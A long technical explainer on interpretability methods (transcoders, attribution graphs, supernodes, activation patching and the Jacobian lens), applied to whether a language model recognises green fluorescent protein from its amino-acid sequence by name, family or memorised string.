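The GFP graph might begin in the same way, with residues combining into motifs and motifs into larger units. But the arrows in these circuits, like those in any attribution graph, are only hypotheses. The circuits also can't be exact copies of the model's computation, because they scored higher than ESM-2 on families where it did poorly, averaging 0.43 to its 0.39. The researchers think this happens because the transcoder filters out noise.

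They mutated the sequence and recorded which features changed. GB1 is a small bacterial protein domain that binds antibodies, and it needs the tryptophan at position 43. When glutamine replaced this tryptophan, two tryptophan features necessarily switched off. A feature for contacts between water-repelling residues also weakened, which is more informative. A different mutation, which improves binding, left the original features active and switched on a new one for residues that face the protein's interior.

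ProtoMech's steering experiments changed the model's features directly for seven proteins, including GFP. The researchers fixed selected features at high values and made up to five of the mutations that the model then favoured. The resulting GFP variants averaged a predicted score of 4.17, compared with 2.74 for random mutations. Per-layer transcoders did better on GFP, at 4.40, although ProtoMech scored higher in most of the comparisons overall. Another neural network produced these scores, so they don't show that the variants would glow, but they suggest that ESM-2 has features relevant to GFP's function, even though it was never given the protein's name.

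### From motifs to families

Nainani and colleagues tested whether motif features cause family features to become active. They used a larger ESM-2 model and a different task, predicting contacts, which are pairs of residues that lie close together in the folded protein. They hid much of the sequence of MetXA, a bacterial enzyme. Revealing two more residues raised the score for a set of contacts from 0.02 to 0.58.

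This gave the researchers two nearly identical inputs with very different results. They ran the model on the better input and replaced the activation of one feature at one position with its value from the worse input. They repeated this for every feature and position to find which feature-position pairs mattered. Keeping only 0.022% of all pairs at their values from the better input preserved 70% of the score. For the second protein, a topoisomerase called TOP2, 0.015% was enough.

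In layer 4, many of the important features were motif detectors. One is active two places before an isoleucine, and in MetXA it switched on only when the isoleucine at position 133 became visible. In layers 8 and 12, the important features included domain detectors. To test the link between motif and domain detectors, the researchers set a motif feature to its value from the worse input and recorded the domain feature's new value. They then ran the better input again, changing only the domain feature, which they set to the recorded value. Any drop in the contact score must have come through that pair of features. In MetXA, four kinds of motif feature affected the layer 12 detector for the enzyme's alpha/beta hydrolase fold. In TOP2, several motif features affected a single domain detector in layer 16.

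This is the best causal evidence that a language model builds up a protein's family from short motifs, although it covers only two proteins and one task. It also shows why a GFP graph could be hard to read. Many of the motifs fix only one residue, so each is the kind of weak clue that default pruning deletes. In layer 8, resetting the detectors for domains that MetXA doesn't have removed 38% of the score that the layer's features had to supply, while resetting the detector for its own domain removed about 10%. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. The labels may also be too narrow, because these features may represent shapes that several families share. Either way, a GFP graph could contain a family step without any feature labelled "fluorescent protein".

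### Reading from left to right

ProGen3 can work from left to right, as general-purpose language models do, so it is more comparable to them than ESM-2 is. In *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*, Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues (2026) adapted ProtoMech to a small version of ProGen3 and called the result ProGenMech.

The original ProGen3 and the replacement model each received the first 80% of a protein and generated the rest. The original then scored the new residues by average negative log-likelihood, which was 2.00 for its own continuations and 2.50 for the replacement's. The replacement therefore recovered about 60% of the original's likelihood per residue (e^(2.00−2.50) ≈ 0.6). Circuits with fewer than 2% of the features recovered 58%.

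When ProGen3 is about to write the D of a kinase's HRD motif, features for arginine in layers 1 and 2 feed a layer 5 feature for the catalytic loop. This feature feeds a layer 7 feature for HRD and parts of the ATP-binding site, and a layer 8 feature then favours D. The same layer 7 feature contributes again 19 residues later, when the model completes another kinase motif, DFG, so it may represent something broader than HRD, such as a kinase's active site.

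Tsui and colleagues also mutated GRB2, a human signalling protein. One beneficial mutation raised the contribution of a feature linked to stability by more than 58%, and a harmful one lowered the contribution of a binding-site feature by about 57%. But when they changed the features directly to steer ProGen3's output, the sequences were no more likely to be functional, by the model's own scoring, than unsteered ones. The small model tended to generate repetitive sequences with or without steering, so this result is weak evidence about the circuits, whose causal role is still unconfirmed.

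In a left-to-right model, the position where a feature first activates shows how much of the sequence it needed. If a GFP feature appears after ten residues, it must rely on the protein's well-known opening, but if it appears only after 150, the model has probably combined clues from much of the chain. A researcher can plot the feature's activation along the sequence before computing any attribution graph.

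### Copying and defaults

A model can also get a residue right without recognising the protein. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) examines how two protein language models fill in a hidden residue when the stretch around it occurs twice in the protein. The models chose the correct residue about 99% of the time when the two copies were identical and 79% when they differed by some substitutions.

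The researchers made a second version of each protein, replacing every residue in the intact copy with the most similar amino acid. They then replaced the activations in parts of the model with those from this version and measured how much the prediction worsened. About 14% of the attention heads and MLPs were enough to preserve 85% of the performance on identical repeats, and about 17% were enough on approximate ones. Early layers contain neurons that respond to groups of similar amino acids, such as isoleucine and valine. In the middle layers, induction heads find the matching position in the other repeat and copy the residue from there.

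Text models have induction heads too, so a prompt should not contain the same stretch of sequence twice. This is another reason to avoid the full precursor of human ubiquitin. A model could continue the precursor's third copy of ubiquitin from the first two without recognising the protein.

A model can also predict a residue correctly by relying on a default. Most proteins start with methionine, and when the first residue is hidden, ESM-2 usually predicts it. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found in *Retrieval and competition* that the smallest ESM-2 model predicts methionine even for most proteins that start with something else. It also put methionine first for 57 of 63 varied test sequences, including shuffled proteins and random letters.

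The researchers traced the default prediction of methionine to one attention head in the last layer, which reads from the marker at the start of the sequence. Switching off that head broke the prediction in about 65% of sequences, and blocking only its attention to the marker had nearly the same effect. When they followed the hidden residue with a growing chain of alanines, methionine's score stayed about the same, but alanine's rose and overtook it after nine or ten alanines.

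A general-purpose model's tendency to answer "human" could work in the same way, as a roughly constant push towards that answer that evidence from the sequence has to overcome. In the graph, this push would come mostly from the question or the start of the prompt. It should also be about the same size for GFP and for a shuffled copy, so comparing the two sequences can distinguish it from recognition.

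### What carries over to a general-purpose model

Some parts of a text model seem to be reusable for proteins. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained small additions to Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, so that it could predict protein structures. Its predictions depend largely on a small set of attention heads that track which residues touch, and these overlap with the heads that match repeated tokens in the original Qwen. But this model receives each protein as one vector per residue, produced by a protein language model. The original Qwen3-8B, given the amino-acid letters as text, scored only 0.110 on predicting standard function terms, compared with 0.683 for the trained system. It may have scored lower partly because it was unfamiliar with the answer format, but it probably has few of the motif and family circuits found in ESM-2.

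Tokenisation also changes the early steps. ESM-2 receives one residue per token, so a feature for arginine can form immediately. A general-purpose model may receive the R of HRD inside different chunks in different kinases, and has to detect that these chunks all contain an R in the same place. Its motif features, if it has any, may therefore appear in later layers.

The position of family features should carry over better to general-purpose models. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025), a review, cites evidence that features for specific families are most prominent in early and middle layers and decline towards the end. In a general-purpose model, the natural place to look for them is the sequence tokens, before attention moves the result to the question tokens.

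Protein language models never learn proteins' names, so the comparison with general-purpose models ends there. Studying them can show how a model gets from letters to a family, and perhaps to a specific protein, but not how it gets from that identity to facts in text. It also can't show whether a general-purpose model relies on motifs or on a memorised string when it could use either.

### Recalling a string or recognising motifs

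A model could identify a protein by recalling its sequence, which would work for any memorised string of characters, or by recognising motifs, which depends on residues that matter in many related proteins.

To test whether a model has memorised a string, we can give it the first part and check whether it reproduces the rest exactly. *FictionalQA* (2025) defines verbatim memorisation this way, and notes that models often learn facts without memorising any text that contains them. So a model may recognise GFP without being able to recite its sequence, and even if it can recite the sequence, it may recognise the protein by other means.

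*Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model, cites earlier findings that the first tokens in the context trigger recall most strongly, and that recall weakens as the memorised passage moves further from the start. The Apertus model didn't show this pattern because its training method skipped some tokens to prevent memorisation. Putting a few words before the sequence helps the transcoders, but for most models it might make recall harder, so the recognition test should include those words.

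The newest closed models probably recall some proteins and infer others from the sequence. In Mungall and Joachimiak's study, the answers about "inactive" kinases suggested recall. But for YrfG, the enzyme whose catalytic aspartate UniProt probably misplaces, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon all chose the position that related enzymes support, which they can't have taken from the UniProt entry. UniProt also gives implausible names to two of the test proteins, such as "Glycerol dehydrogenase" for a small membrane protein, and neither Claude model repeated them.

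### A substitution test

The two methods should respond differently to a conservative substitution, which replaces an amino acid with a similar one, such as isoleucine with valine or lysine with arginine. This usually leaves a motif recognisable but breaks an exact match, as any other change would. The following test uses this difference, though nobody appears to have run it on a general-purpose model.

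For GFP, the researcher makes four altered versions, each with about 40 of the 238 residues affected:

- **Similar:** about every sixth residue becomes a similar amino acid, chosen with BLOSUM62, a standard table of how readily amino acids replace one another in evolution.
- **Dissimilar:** the same positions change, but to very different amino acids.
- **Opening:** the first 40 residues appear in shuffled order.
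- **Later stretch:** 40 residues from the second half appear in shuffled order.

The first two versions leave the light-emitting residues, 65 to 67, unchanged. They should also alter about the same number of tokens. For each version, the researcher measures how much the sequence raises the log-probability of the protein's name, using the gain defined earlier, and divides by the gain for the original sequence. Call the result R. The most useful number is then

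D = R(similar) − R(dissimilar)

Suppose the gain is 6.0 for the original, 4.8 for the similar version and 1.2 for the dissimilar one. Then D is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The model treats similar amino acids as nearly interchangeable, which is evidence that it recognises motifs. If both versions keep only a tenth of the gain, D is zero and the model seems to match exact strings.

| Version | Recall from the opening | Recall from several memorised stretches | Recognition by motifs |
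|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Mostly kept |
| Dissimilar | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Much weaker |
| Opening | Lost | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |
| Later stretch | Kept | Mostly kept | Mostly kept, unless it breaks an important motif |

Damaging the opening of the sequence is not enough on its own, because a model that has memorised several stretches of GFP would pass this test as easily as one that uses motifs. D can also distinguish motif use from memorisation that tolerates a few errors, since a model relying on a memorised string should tolerate substitutions with similar and dissimilar amino acids equally well.

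*ProtLingo* (2026) describes a protein language model with a separate memory for short stretches of sequence. The researchers compared conservative with non-conservative substitutions, and changes inside motifs with changes outside them, and found that the memory was selectively sensitive to disrupted motifs.

Each version needs several randomly generated copies, because a single substitution could destroy an important motif. The researcher should also check in a sequence database that GFP is still the closest known relative of each scattered version, and avoid substitutions found in popular laboratory variants, which the model may have memorised separately.

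Scoring the family as well as the name would help show how the model recognises a protein. If the model still outputs "fluorescent protein" for the similar version but no longer outputs "GFP", it may recognise the family from motifs and the specific protein from a memorised string. Running the same versions through the transcoders would show which features correspond to the family and which to the name.

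## Finding the identity step in the graph

Even after pruning, a graph for GFP and the animal question could have hundreds of nodes between the letters and "jellyfish". To find out whether the model took the name route, a researcher has to decide which nodes represent GFP and how much the answer depends on them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku for two prompts with an unstated middle step.

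### A state and a diagnosis

One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In its graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these promote "Austin". A direct edge also connects the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

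Lindsey and colleagues found several features representing Texas, each active on a different kind of text about the state. They grouped these into a supernode, a set of features with related meanings treated as a single node, and left out features specific to Dallas or Austin. They fixed the groups before running any interventions, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tests the graph by setting each group of features to −2 times its normal activity in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features switched off the Texas features, and the most probable answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Inhibiting the Texas features lowered the probability of "Austin" from 98% to 6%, and also adding California features raised that of "Sacramento" to 97%.

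So the model does use Texas. But the experiment doesn't measure the shortcut, because multiplying the Texas features by −2 pushes the model away from Texas instead of just removing their effect. If they had been set to zero, the direct path from Dallas might have been enough to keep "Austin" as the top answer.

The other prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude has to say which other symptom to check for. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that isn't mentioned in the prompt.

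The graph contained features for preeclampsia, some of which are most active on the word itself. The pregnancy features contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure features, and the other symptoms contributed less. The preeclampsia features fed features for the two symptoms in the answers. The graph also contained a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off and the top answer became decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis.

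The preeclampsia diagnosis is closer to a protein prompt than the Dallas question is. "Dallas" alone is enough to identify Texas, but the model has to combine symptoms to identify preeclampsia, because headache and nausea each fit many conditions. Likewise, a fragment such as "KG" occurs in many proteins, so it takes a combination of many fragments to identify GFP. If a model instead recognises GFP from the famous opening of its sequence, the graph would look more like the one for Dallas. The diagnosis is still easier than GFP, because each symptom is a word with a well-known link to the disease.

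The diagnosis case also suggests that inhibiting GFP features should change the answer to "coral" if the model had represented DsRed as an alternative, or to a default such as "human" if it had represented no alternative.

Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases because the graphs were informative, and some of their other medical graphs were less clear. For a patient with a sudden severe headache, features for bleeding around the brain led to a question about neck stiffness, but features for meningitis, an unlikely diagnosis, were also active. For a patient with signs of heart failure, the graph contained a second heart condition that got little input from the listed symptoms. A GFP graph could have the same gap, with a node that clearly affects the answer but has no clear origin in the amino-acid letters.

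### Criteria for an identity supernode

The preeclampsia supernode included features for the word, for general discussion of the condition and for its symptoms. A GFP supernode needs to be narrower. If it included features for fluorescence, every route to "fluorescence" would seem to pass through the protein's identity. Ameisen and colleagues' Michael Jordan supernode also included features for other celebrities. That was good enough to explain the answer "basketball", but a GFP supernode that included features for other fluorescent proteins could not separate the name route from the family route.

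The following criteria are a proposal:

- The features are active near the end of GFP's sequence and also after the written name, in a sentence such as "The researchers attached GFP to the protein".
- They are inactive, or nearly so, for shuffled copies of the sequence and for relatives such as DsRed.
- Most of their input traces back to sequence tokens, not to the question or to error nodes.
- They raise the score of the right answer to both the function question and the animal question.

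The written-name criterion matters because a feature for the chunk MSKGEELFTG, which would belong to the direct route, could meet all the other criteria. Such a feature is inactive for relatives and shuffled copies, gets its input from the sequence, and may well make both "fluorescence" and "jellyfish" more likely.

This test needs some tolerance, because transcoders often split one concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active for all twelve. GFP could be split in the same way, with some features for articles that mention it and others for its sequence.

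When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the parts of the graphs that the languages shared contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. For GFP, the researcher should therefore compare the features' activity before pruning and accept a partial match.

A model might also represent GFP differently after reading its sequence than after reading its name, as the hypothesis about outputs and inputs in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* would predict. An identity step would then fail the written-name test. An alternative test is to give the model each half of the sequence in a separate prompt. A chunk feature can respond to only one half, unless the chunk occurs in both. A feature that responds to both halves probably represents the protein or its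 family, and testing it on DsRed can distinguish between the two. This works only if the model can name GFP from each half alone.

Grouping features by hand takes an experienced researcher about two hours per prompt, according to an estimate cited in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong. At that rate, twenty proteins would take a working week. The post proposes grouping features by how they respond to a set of test prompts instead of by how similar they look.

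*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses random sets of features as a control for each labelled group. Each random set has the same number of features in every layer as the labelled group and is drawn from outside all the labelled groups. If inhibiting a random set weakens the "jellyfish" output as much as inhibiting the GFP supernode does, the label "GFP" explains little.

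### Telling GFP from its family and from the answer

Comparing GFP with DsRed distinguishes features for GFP from features for fluorescent proteins in general, but not from features for jellyfish. Aequorin is a good control for jellyfish features because it comes from the same jellyfish as GFP but belongs to a different family. The table shows when each kind of feature should be active if the model can name all three proteins.

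| What the feature represents | GFP's letters | The name "GFP" | DsRed's letters | Aequorin's letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFP's opening letters | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Fluorescent proteins | Active | Active | Active | Inactive |
| GFP | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Jellyfish | Active | Active | Inactive | Active |
| "Say 'jellyfish' next" | Only with the animal question | Only with the animal question | Inactive | Only with the animal question |

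Many articles discuss GFP and aequorin together, so a GFP feature may be weakly active for aequorin too.

A feature's position also helps show its role. If the question comes after the sequence, a feature at the sequence tokens can't be a response to the question, though the model may already have recalled the jellyfish before reaching it. Features that only promote the next word usually appear in late layers at the last token of the prompt.

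The absence of a family feature is harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so the general feature no longer activates for those cases. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate for New York or Los Angeles. A transcoder might likewise have a single feature for all fluorescent proteins except GFP. The graph would then contain a feature for GFP but not one for its family, even if the model represents both.

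If both nodes are present, the edge between them shows which came first. An edge from the family to GFP means the model narrowed the class down to one protein. An edge from GFP to the family means the model identified the protein and then retrieved its class. In that case, part of the family's effect on the answer depends on the protein's identity.

### How much of the answer passes through GFP

In an invented example, "jellyfish" gets 50% of its input from a GFP node, 30% from a family node and 20% from error nodes. The family node gets 40% of its input from the GFP node and the rest from sequence features that don't depend on it.

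through identity = 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.62

bypassing identity = 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18

unexplained = 0.20

The direct edge from GFP accounts for only 0.50. The other 0.12 reaches the answer through the family node.

For a larger graph, imagine walking backwards from the answer. At each node, the walker picks one of the incoming edges at random, with a probability equal to that edge's share of the node's input, and stops on reaching a token or an error node. The share that passes through identity is the probability that the walk visits a GFP node. To compute it, the researcher deletes the GFP nodes from the matrix of normalised edges, leaves the remaining edges unchanged, and recalculates the influence matrix, here called B′:

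through identity = 1 − Σ_r B′(answer, r)

The sum runs over all tokens and error nodes r. In the example, it is 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38, which again gives 0.62.

Adding up the influence of the individual GFP features would count the same path several times if one GFP feature feeds another, as in the per-layer graph with seven Copenhagen features in a row. The sum can then exceed 1.

The result depends on the labels. Suppose one feature in the GFP node, which supplies 0.10 of the answer's input, also responds to DsRed. It then belongs in the family node. If the family node still gets 40% of its input from GFP, the share through identity falls to 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.56. The researcher should therefore repeat the calculation with every doubtful feature moved to the family node.

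Error nodes further back also limit what the graph can explain. If half of the family node's other input came from error nodes, only 0.09 could be shown to bypass GFP, and 0.29 would be unexplained. If error nodes fed the GFP node, the 0.62 would not change, but the graph would no longer explain how the model recognised the protein.

A share of 0.62 does not mean that removing GFP would lower the probability of "jellyfish" by 62%, since other routes may compensate and probabilities don't change in proportion to logits. The share also applies to only one prompt. The research review on Neuronpedia describes attribution graphs as "execution traces" that show one run of the model, not its general algorithm. A claim about how the model handles proteins in general would need similar shares for many proteins.

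### Negative edges

The example has only positive edges, but in a real graph some features lower the score of the answer. Suppose that the edges into "jellyfish" are +5 from GFP, +3 from the family and +2 from errors, and that a default tendency to answer "human" contributes −4. GFP's share then depends on how one treats the negative edge:

| Treatment | Calculation | GFP's share |
|---|---|---|
| Take absolute values | 5 / (5 + 3 + 2 + 4) | 36% |
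| Set negative edges to zero | 5 / (5 + 3 + 2) | 50% |
| Use the net total | 5 / (5 + 3 + 2 − 4) | 83% |

Ameisen and colleagues allow either of the first two treatments. The net total is a poor basis for shares, because the positive shares add up to more than 100% and grow without limit as the total approaches zero.

Setting negative edges to zero deletes paths in which two negative edges in a row help the answer. For example, GFP features might weaken the "human" features, which suppress "jellyfish". Lindsey and colleagues found a similar arrangement in their English prompt about opposites, where features for an English quotation mark suppress features that would otherwise suppress the word "large". Taking absolute values preserves these paths but also counts paths that suppress the answer.

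Grouping can hide further conflicts. If one GFP feature contributes +3 and another −1, the supernode's net effect is +2, while the absolute values add up to 4. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to affect later nodes in the same direction, so a GFP supernode with mixed effects probably needs splitting. If the share through identity is above one half with one way of counting opposing contributions and far below it with another, we can't tell from the graph which route was more important.

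### Direct edges that may not be real

A direct edge from the sequence to "jellyfish" may be evidence for the direct route. The edge from Dallas to "Austin", for example, is plausible because the two cities often appear together in text. But a graph can also contain a direct edge where the model took two steps.

One possible cause is that the graph leaves out how features change where attention heads attend. In the prompts about opposites, the features for "opposite" seem to influence "large" partly in this way. A GFP feature might likewise direct attention to a token that carries information about jellyfish. The graph would then contain an edge from that token to the answer but none from the GFP feature.

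The cross-layer transcoder itself can also cause a step to be missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues noted this risk in the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post that reports experiments from autumn 2025, argues that training rewards such omissions. It also appeared as a paper of the same title at ICML, a machine learning conference. The researchers built a tiny network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It has four inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and computes

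(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer work out the two XORs. A single neuron in the second layer adds up their outputs and is active only if both XORs are true. Breaking the connection between the layers breaks the network, so the intermediate results are necessary.

The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no features in the second layer. Eight first-layer features served as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A per-layer transcoder, whose first-layer features could not write to the second layer's output, learned second-layer features that read the intermediate results, as the real neuron does.

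Training often favors having an early feature write the result of a later step over having a separate feature represent that step. The sparsity penalty depends on the length of everything a feature writes, taken as one long vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a total length of √9 = 3, so it incurs about the same penalty as three single-layer features rather than nine. When the number of active features is fixed, as in the transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, writing to extra layers adds no penalty.

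For GFP, the amino-acid letters correspond to the inputs, the protein's identity to the XORs, and "jellyfish" to the final output. A transcoder that collapsed the steps would produce edges from the letters to GFP and from the letters to "jellyfish", but none from GFP to "jellyfish". GFP would then look like a by-product even if the model used the protein's name to get to "jellyfish".

A cross-layer feature writes only at its own token position, so it should be able to merge two steps only if the model performs both at the same token. If the model identifies GFP at the end of the sequence and recalls the jellyfish at the end of the question, attention has to carry information between those positions, and the identity step is more likely to appear separately in the graph. The post did not examine attention, so this remains untested.

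### Evidence from real models, and the replies

The researchers also looked for signs of collapse in real language models. In GPT-2 Small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

Kat Dearstyne and Kamal Maher then compared public transcoders for Gemma-2 2B on 60 prompts (a figure caption gives 45). In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all of the positive contribution came from features in the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs it was spread fairly evenly over the layers. This difference is weak evidence of an error. Collapse would produce it, but cross-layer transcoders also shift the contribution towards early layers when they work as intended, because they replace a chain of repeated features with one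 early feature.

A test on the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2 2B has memorised, is more relevant to GFP. The model predicts "sell" at the end of a list of verbs. The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and weakening them changed the prediction to "selling". Weakening them had the same effect in a made-up licence, so they weren't specific to the memorised text. The researchers found no such features in the cross-layer graph, which made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

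GFP's sequence is also well-known text, so a cross-layer graph might make its recognition look like a simple lookup, and sequences of famous proteins may be especially prone to this. The researchers acknowledge that lookup tables may not be feasible for the huge variety of inputs a language model normally receives, but one for GFP's sequence would need very few entries because published copies are nearly identical.

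One reader of the post objected that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but replied that two algorithms can agree on every input and still take different steps, as different multiplication methods do. The reader's standard may be enough for predicting a model's answers, but it isn't enough for the question about GFP, because that dispute is about the steps.

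Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this particular transcoder had missed a feature. The researchers replied that training encourages such misses, but admitted they don't know how Gemma actually completes the licence. The cross-layer graph could be right, and the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

The fix they consider most promising, which they had not tried, is to penalise what a feature writes to each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers incurs nine times the penalty of writing to one. A reader who had used a similar penalty while training transcoders for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. This informal experiment suggests that the fix may not work or that the existing penalty is only part of the cause. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the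 next five layers or so, which would rule out the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training.

### Steps that the transcoder invents

Transcoders can also make the opposite error and contain a feature for something the model doesn't represent. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a model that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. A transcoder normally learned the correct mechanism, with two features for each number, one for positive values and one for negative. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder formed a feature for that list, although the model treated it like any other.

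More repetition and stronger pressure towards sparsity both made such features more likely. If a transcoder is trained on many copies of GFP's sequence, the graph could therefore contain a GFP node that corresponds to nothing in the model. Using per-layer transcoders would not prevent this, since the problem occurs in Olah's example, which has only one layer.

Testing a feature on the protein's written name is a good check. A feature that exists only because the sequence was repeated should not be active after "GFP" in an ordinary sentence.

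Olah also tried to fix this by penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy example, the penalty removed the false feature, but some of the other features were then slightly off.

Shabalin and Piotrowski have since measured how well the Jacobians match in six transcoders for Gemma 3. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 points lower than a selection of the model's own neurons, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all the agreement came from features that closely resemble single neurons, while the others accounted for only about 0.1 in most layers. If no single neuron represents GFP, which seems likely, a GFP feature would be one of the others, and its incoming edges would be among the least reliable in the graph.

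### Comparing graphs

A cross-layer graph can collapse steps and lose the path from GFP to the answer, so finding only direct edges in one is weak evidence for the direct route. Finding a path through GFP in the same graph is stronger evidence for the name route, provided that the GFP features also respond to the written name. For this question, the per-layer graph is better as the main graph, with the cross-layer graph as a check.

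Counting the active features in each layer at the sequence tokens also helps. If the cross-layer transcoder has almost none in the middle layers but the per-layer transcoders have many, it has probably moved later steps into early features.

A third option is to trace the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this in Llama 3.1 8B for questions like the one about Dallas. It found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and showed that altering these neurons' activity could change the model's answer. So the intermediate step in such questions is not just a product of transcoders. The same method could test a disputed GFP graph. If neurons that respond to both the sequence and the written name lie on the path to "jellyfish", the direct edges in the cross-layer graph probably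 hide an identity step. Finding no such neurons would be less informative, because the model may represent GFP across many neurons.

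## Testing the identity step by intervention

A clear path in the GFP graph from the letters to a GFP supernode and then to "jellyfish" would be only a hypothesis about the model, because the graph holds the attention patterns fixed and describes transcoders instead of the model's own MLPs. To find out whether the model uses the identity step, a researcher has to change the protein's representation inside the original model and see whether the answer changes.

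### Total, indirect and direct effects

The effect of such a change needs a unit. A convenient one is the difference between the logits of two answers, here called the margin:

M = logit("jellyfish") − logit("coral")

Anything that raises every animal's score equally leaves the margin unchanged. At a margin of 4.0, "jellyfish" is about 55 times as likely as "coral" (e⁴ ≈ 55), and at −2.0, "coral" is about 7 times as likely as "jellyfish".

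Normally the letters in the prompt and the identity inside the model agree. To make them disagree, the researcher records the model's representation of DsRed while it processes DsRed's sequence, then writes it into a run on GFP's sequence, or the other way round. This gives four combinations, here with invented margins:

| Letters in the prompt | Identity inside the model | Margin |
|---|---|---|
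| GFP | GFP | 4.0 |
| DsRed | DsRed | −2.0 |
| GFP | DsRed | −0.5 |
| DsRed | GFP | 2.8 |

The total effect is the drop in the margin when both the letters and the identity change. The indirect effect, which goes through the identity, is the drop when only the identity changes. The direct effect is the drop when only the letters change and the model keeps GFP's identity.

total = 4.0 − (−2.0) = 6.0

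indirect = 4.0 − (−0.5) = 4.5

direct = 4.0 − 2.8 = 1.2

interaction = 6.0 − 4.5 − 1.2 = 0.3

There is an interaction because changing both at once lowers the margin by slightly more than the two separate changes combined. The result therefore depends on the starting point. Writing GFP's identity into the DsRed run raises the margin from −2.0 to 2.8, an increase of 4.8 rather than 4.5. The identity thus accounts for 75% or 80% of the total effect, and it is best to report both figures.

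A direct effect includes every route that bypasses the identity, not only the direct route. If the second protein were insulin, the effect would include the family route too. It doesn't for GFP and DsRed, because both are fluorescent proteins.

The accuracy of this calculation depends on the replacement. If the researcher changes only part of the model's representation of GFP, the indirect effect will be too small. If the researcher copies the whole activation from the DsRed run, the indirect effect can be too large, because the model may already have recalled "coral" at that point, and the copy would then include the answer as well as the identity.

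Copying whole activations is still useful for locating information. *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* used a model that predicts protein structures and copied activations from a protein containing a hairpin, a common structural element, into the run on a helical protein. Copying the sequence representation produced a hairpin when it was inserted into early blocks (0 to 7), while copying the representation of residue pairs produced one in late blocks. For GFP, a similar sweep over layers could show where to attempt a narrower replacement.

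### The Jacobian lens

A narrower replacement needs a direction that represents one concept. The J-lens provides such a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Let h_ℓ,t be the vector in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. A small change to it affects the final layer at the same position and at all later ones. The Jacobian contains the size of each of these effects, and the lens uses its average:

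J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all positions t, all t′ ≥ t and 1,000 text passages

On a single prompt, the Jacobian would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use it is making of the concept. Averaging over unrelated passages leaves mostly the general tendency. To read an activation h, one multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps, normalisation and the output matrix W_U:

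lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The result is a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens form the readout. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the direction for one token.

To swap two concepts, one first works out how much of each direction the activation contains. Let V be a matrix with the two directions, v_s and v_t, as its columns, and V⁺ its pseudoinverse. Then

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

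where c holds the two amounts and c_swapped holds them in reverse order. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the directions usually overlap. Take v_s = (1, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2.6, 0.8). Measuring h along v_t alone gives 2.2, but h is actually 2 × v_s + 1 × v_t, and the rest of the 2.2 comes from the overlap. After the swap, h′ is 1 × v_s + 2 × v_t = (2.2, 1.6). In a real model with thousands of dimensions, everything outside the plane of the two directions stays as it was.

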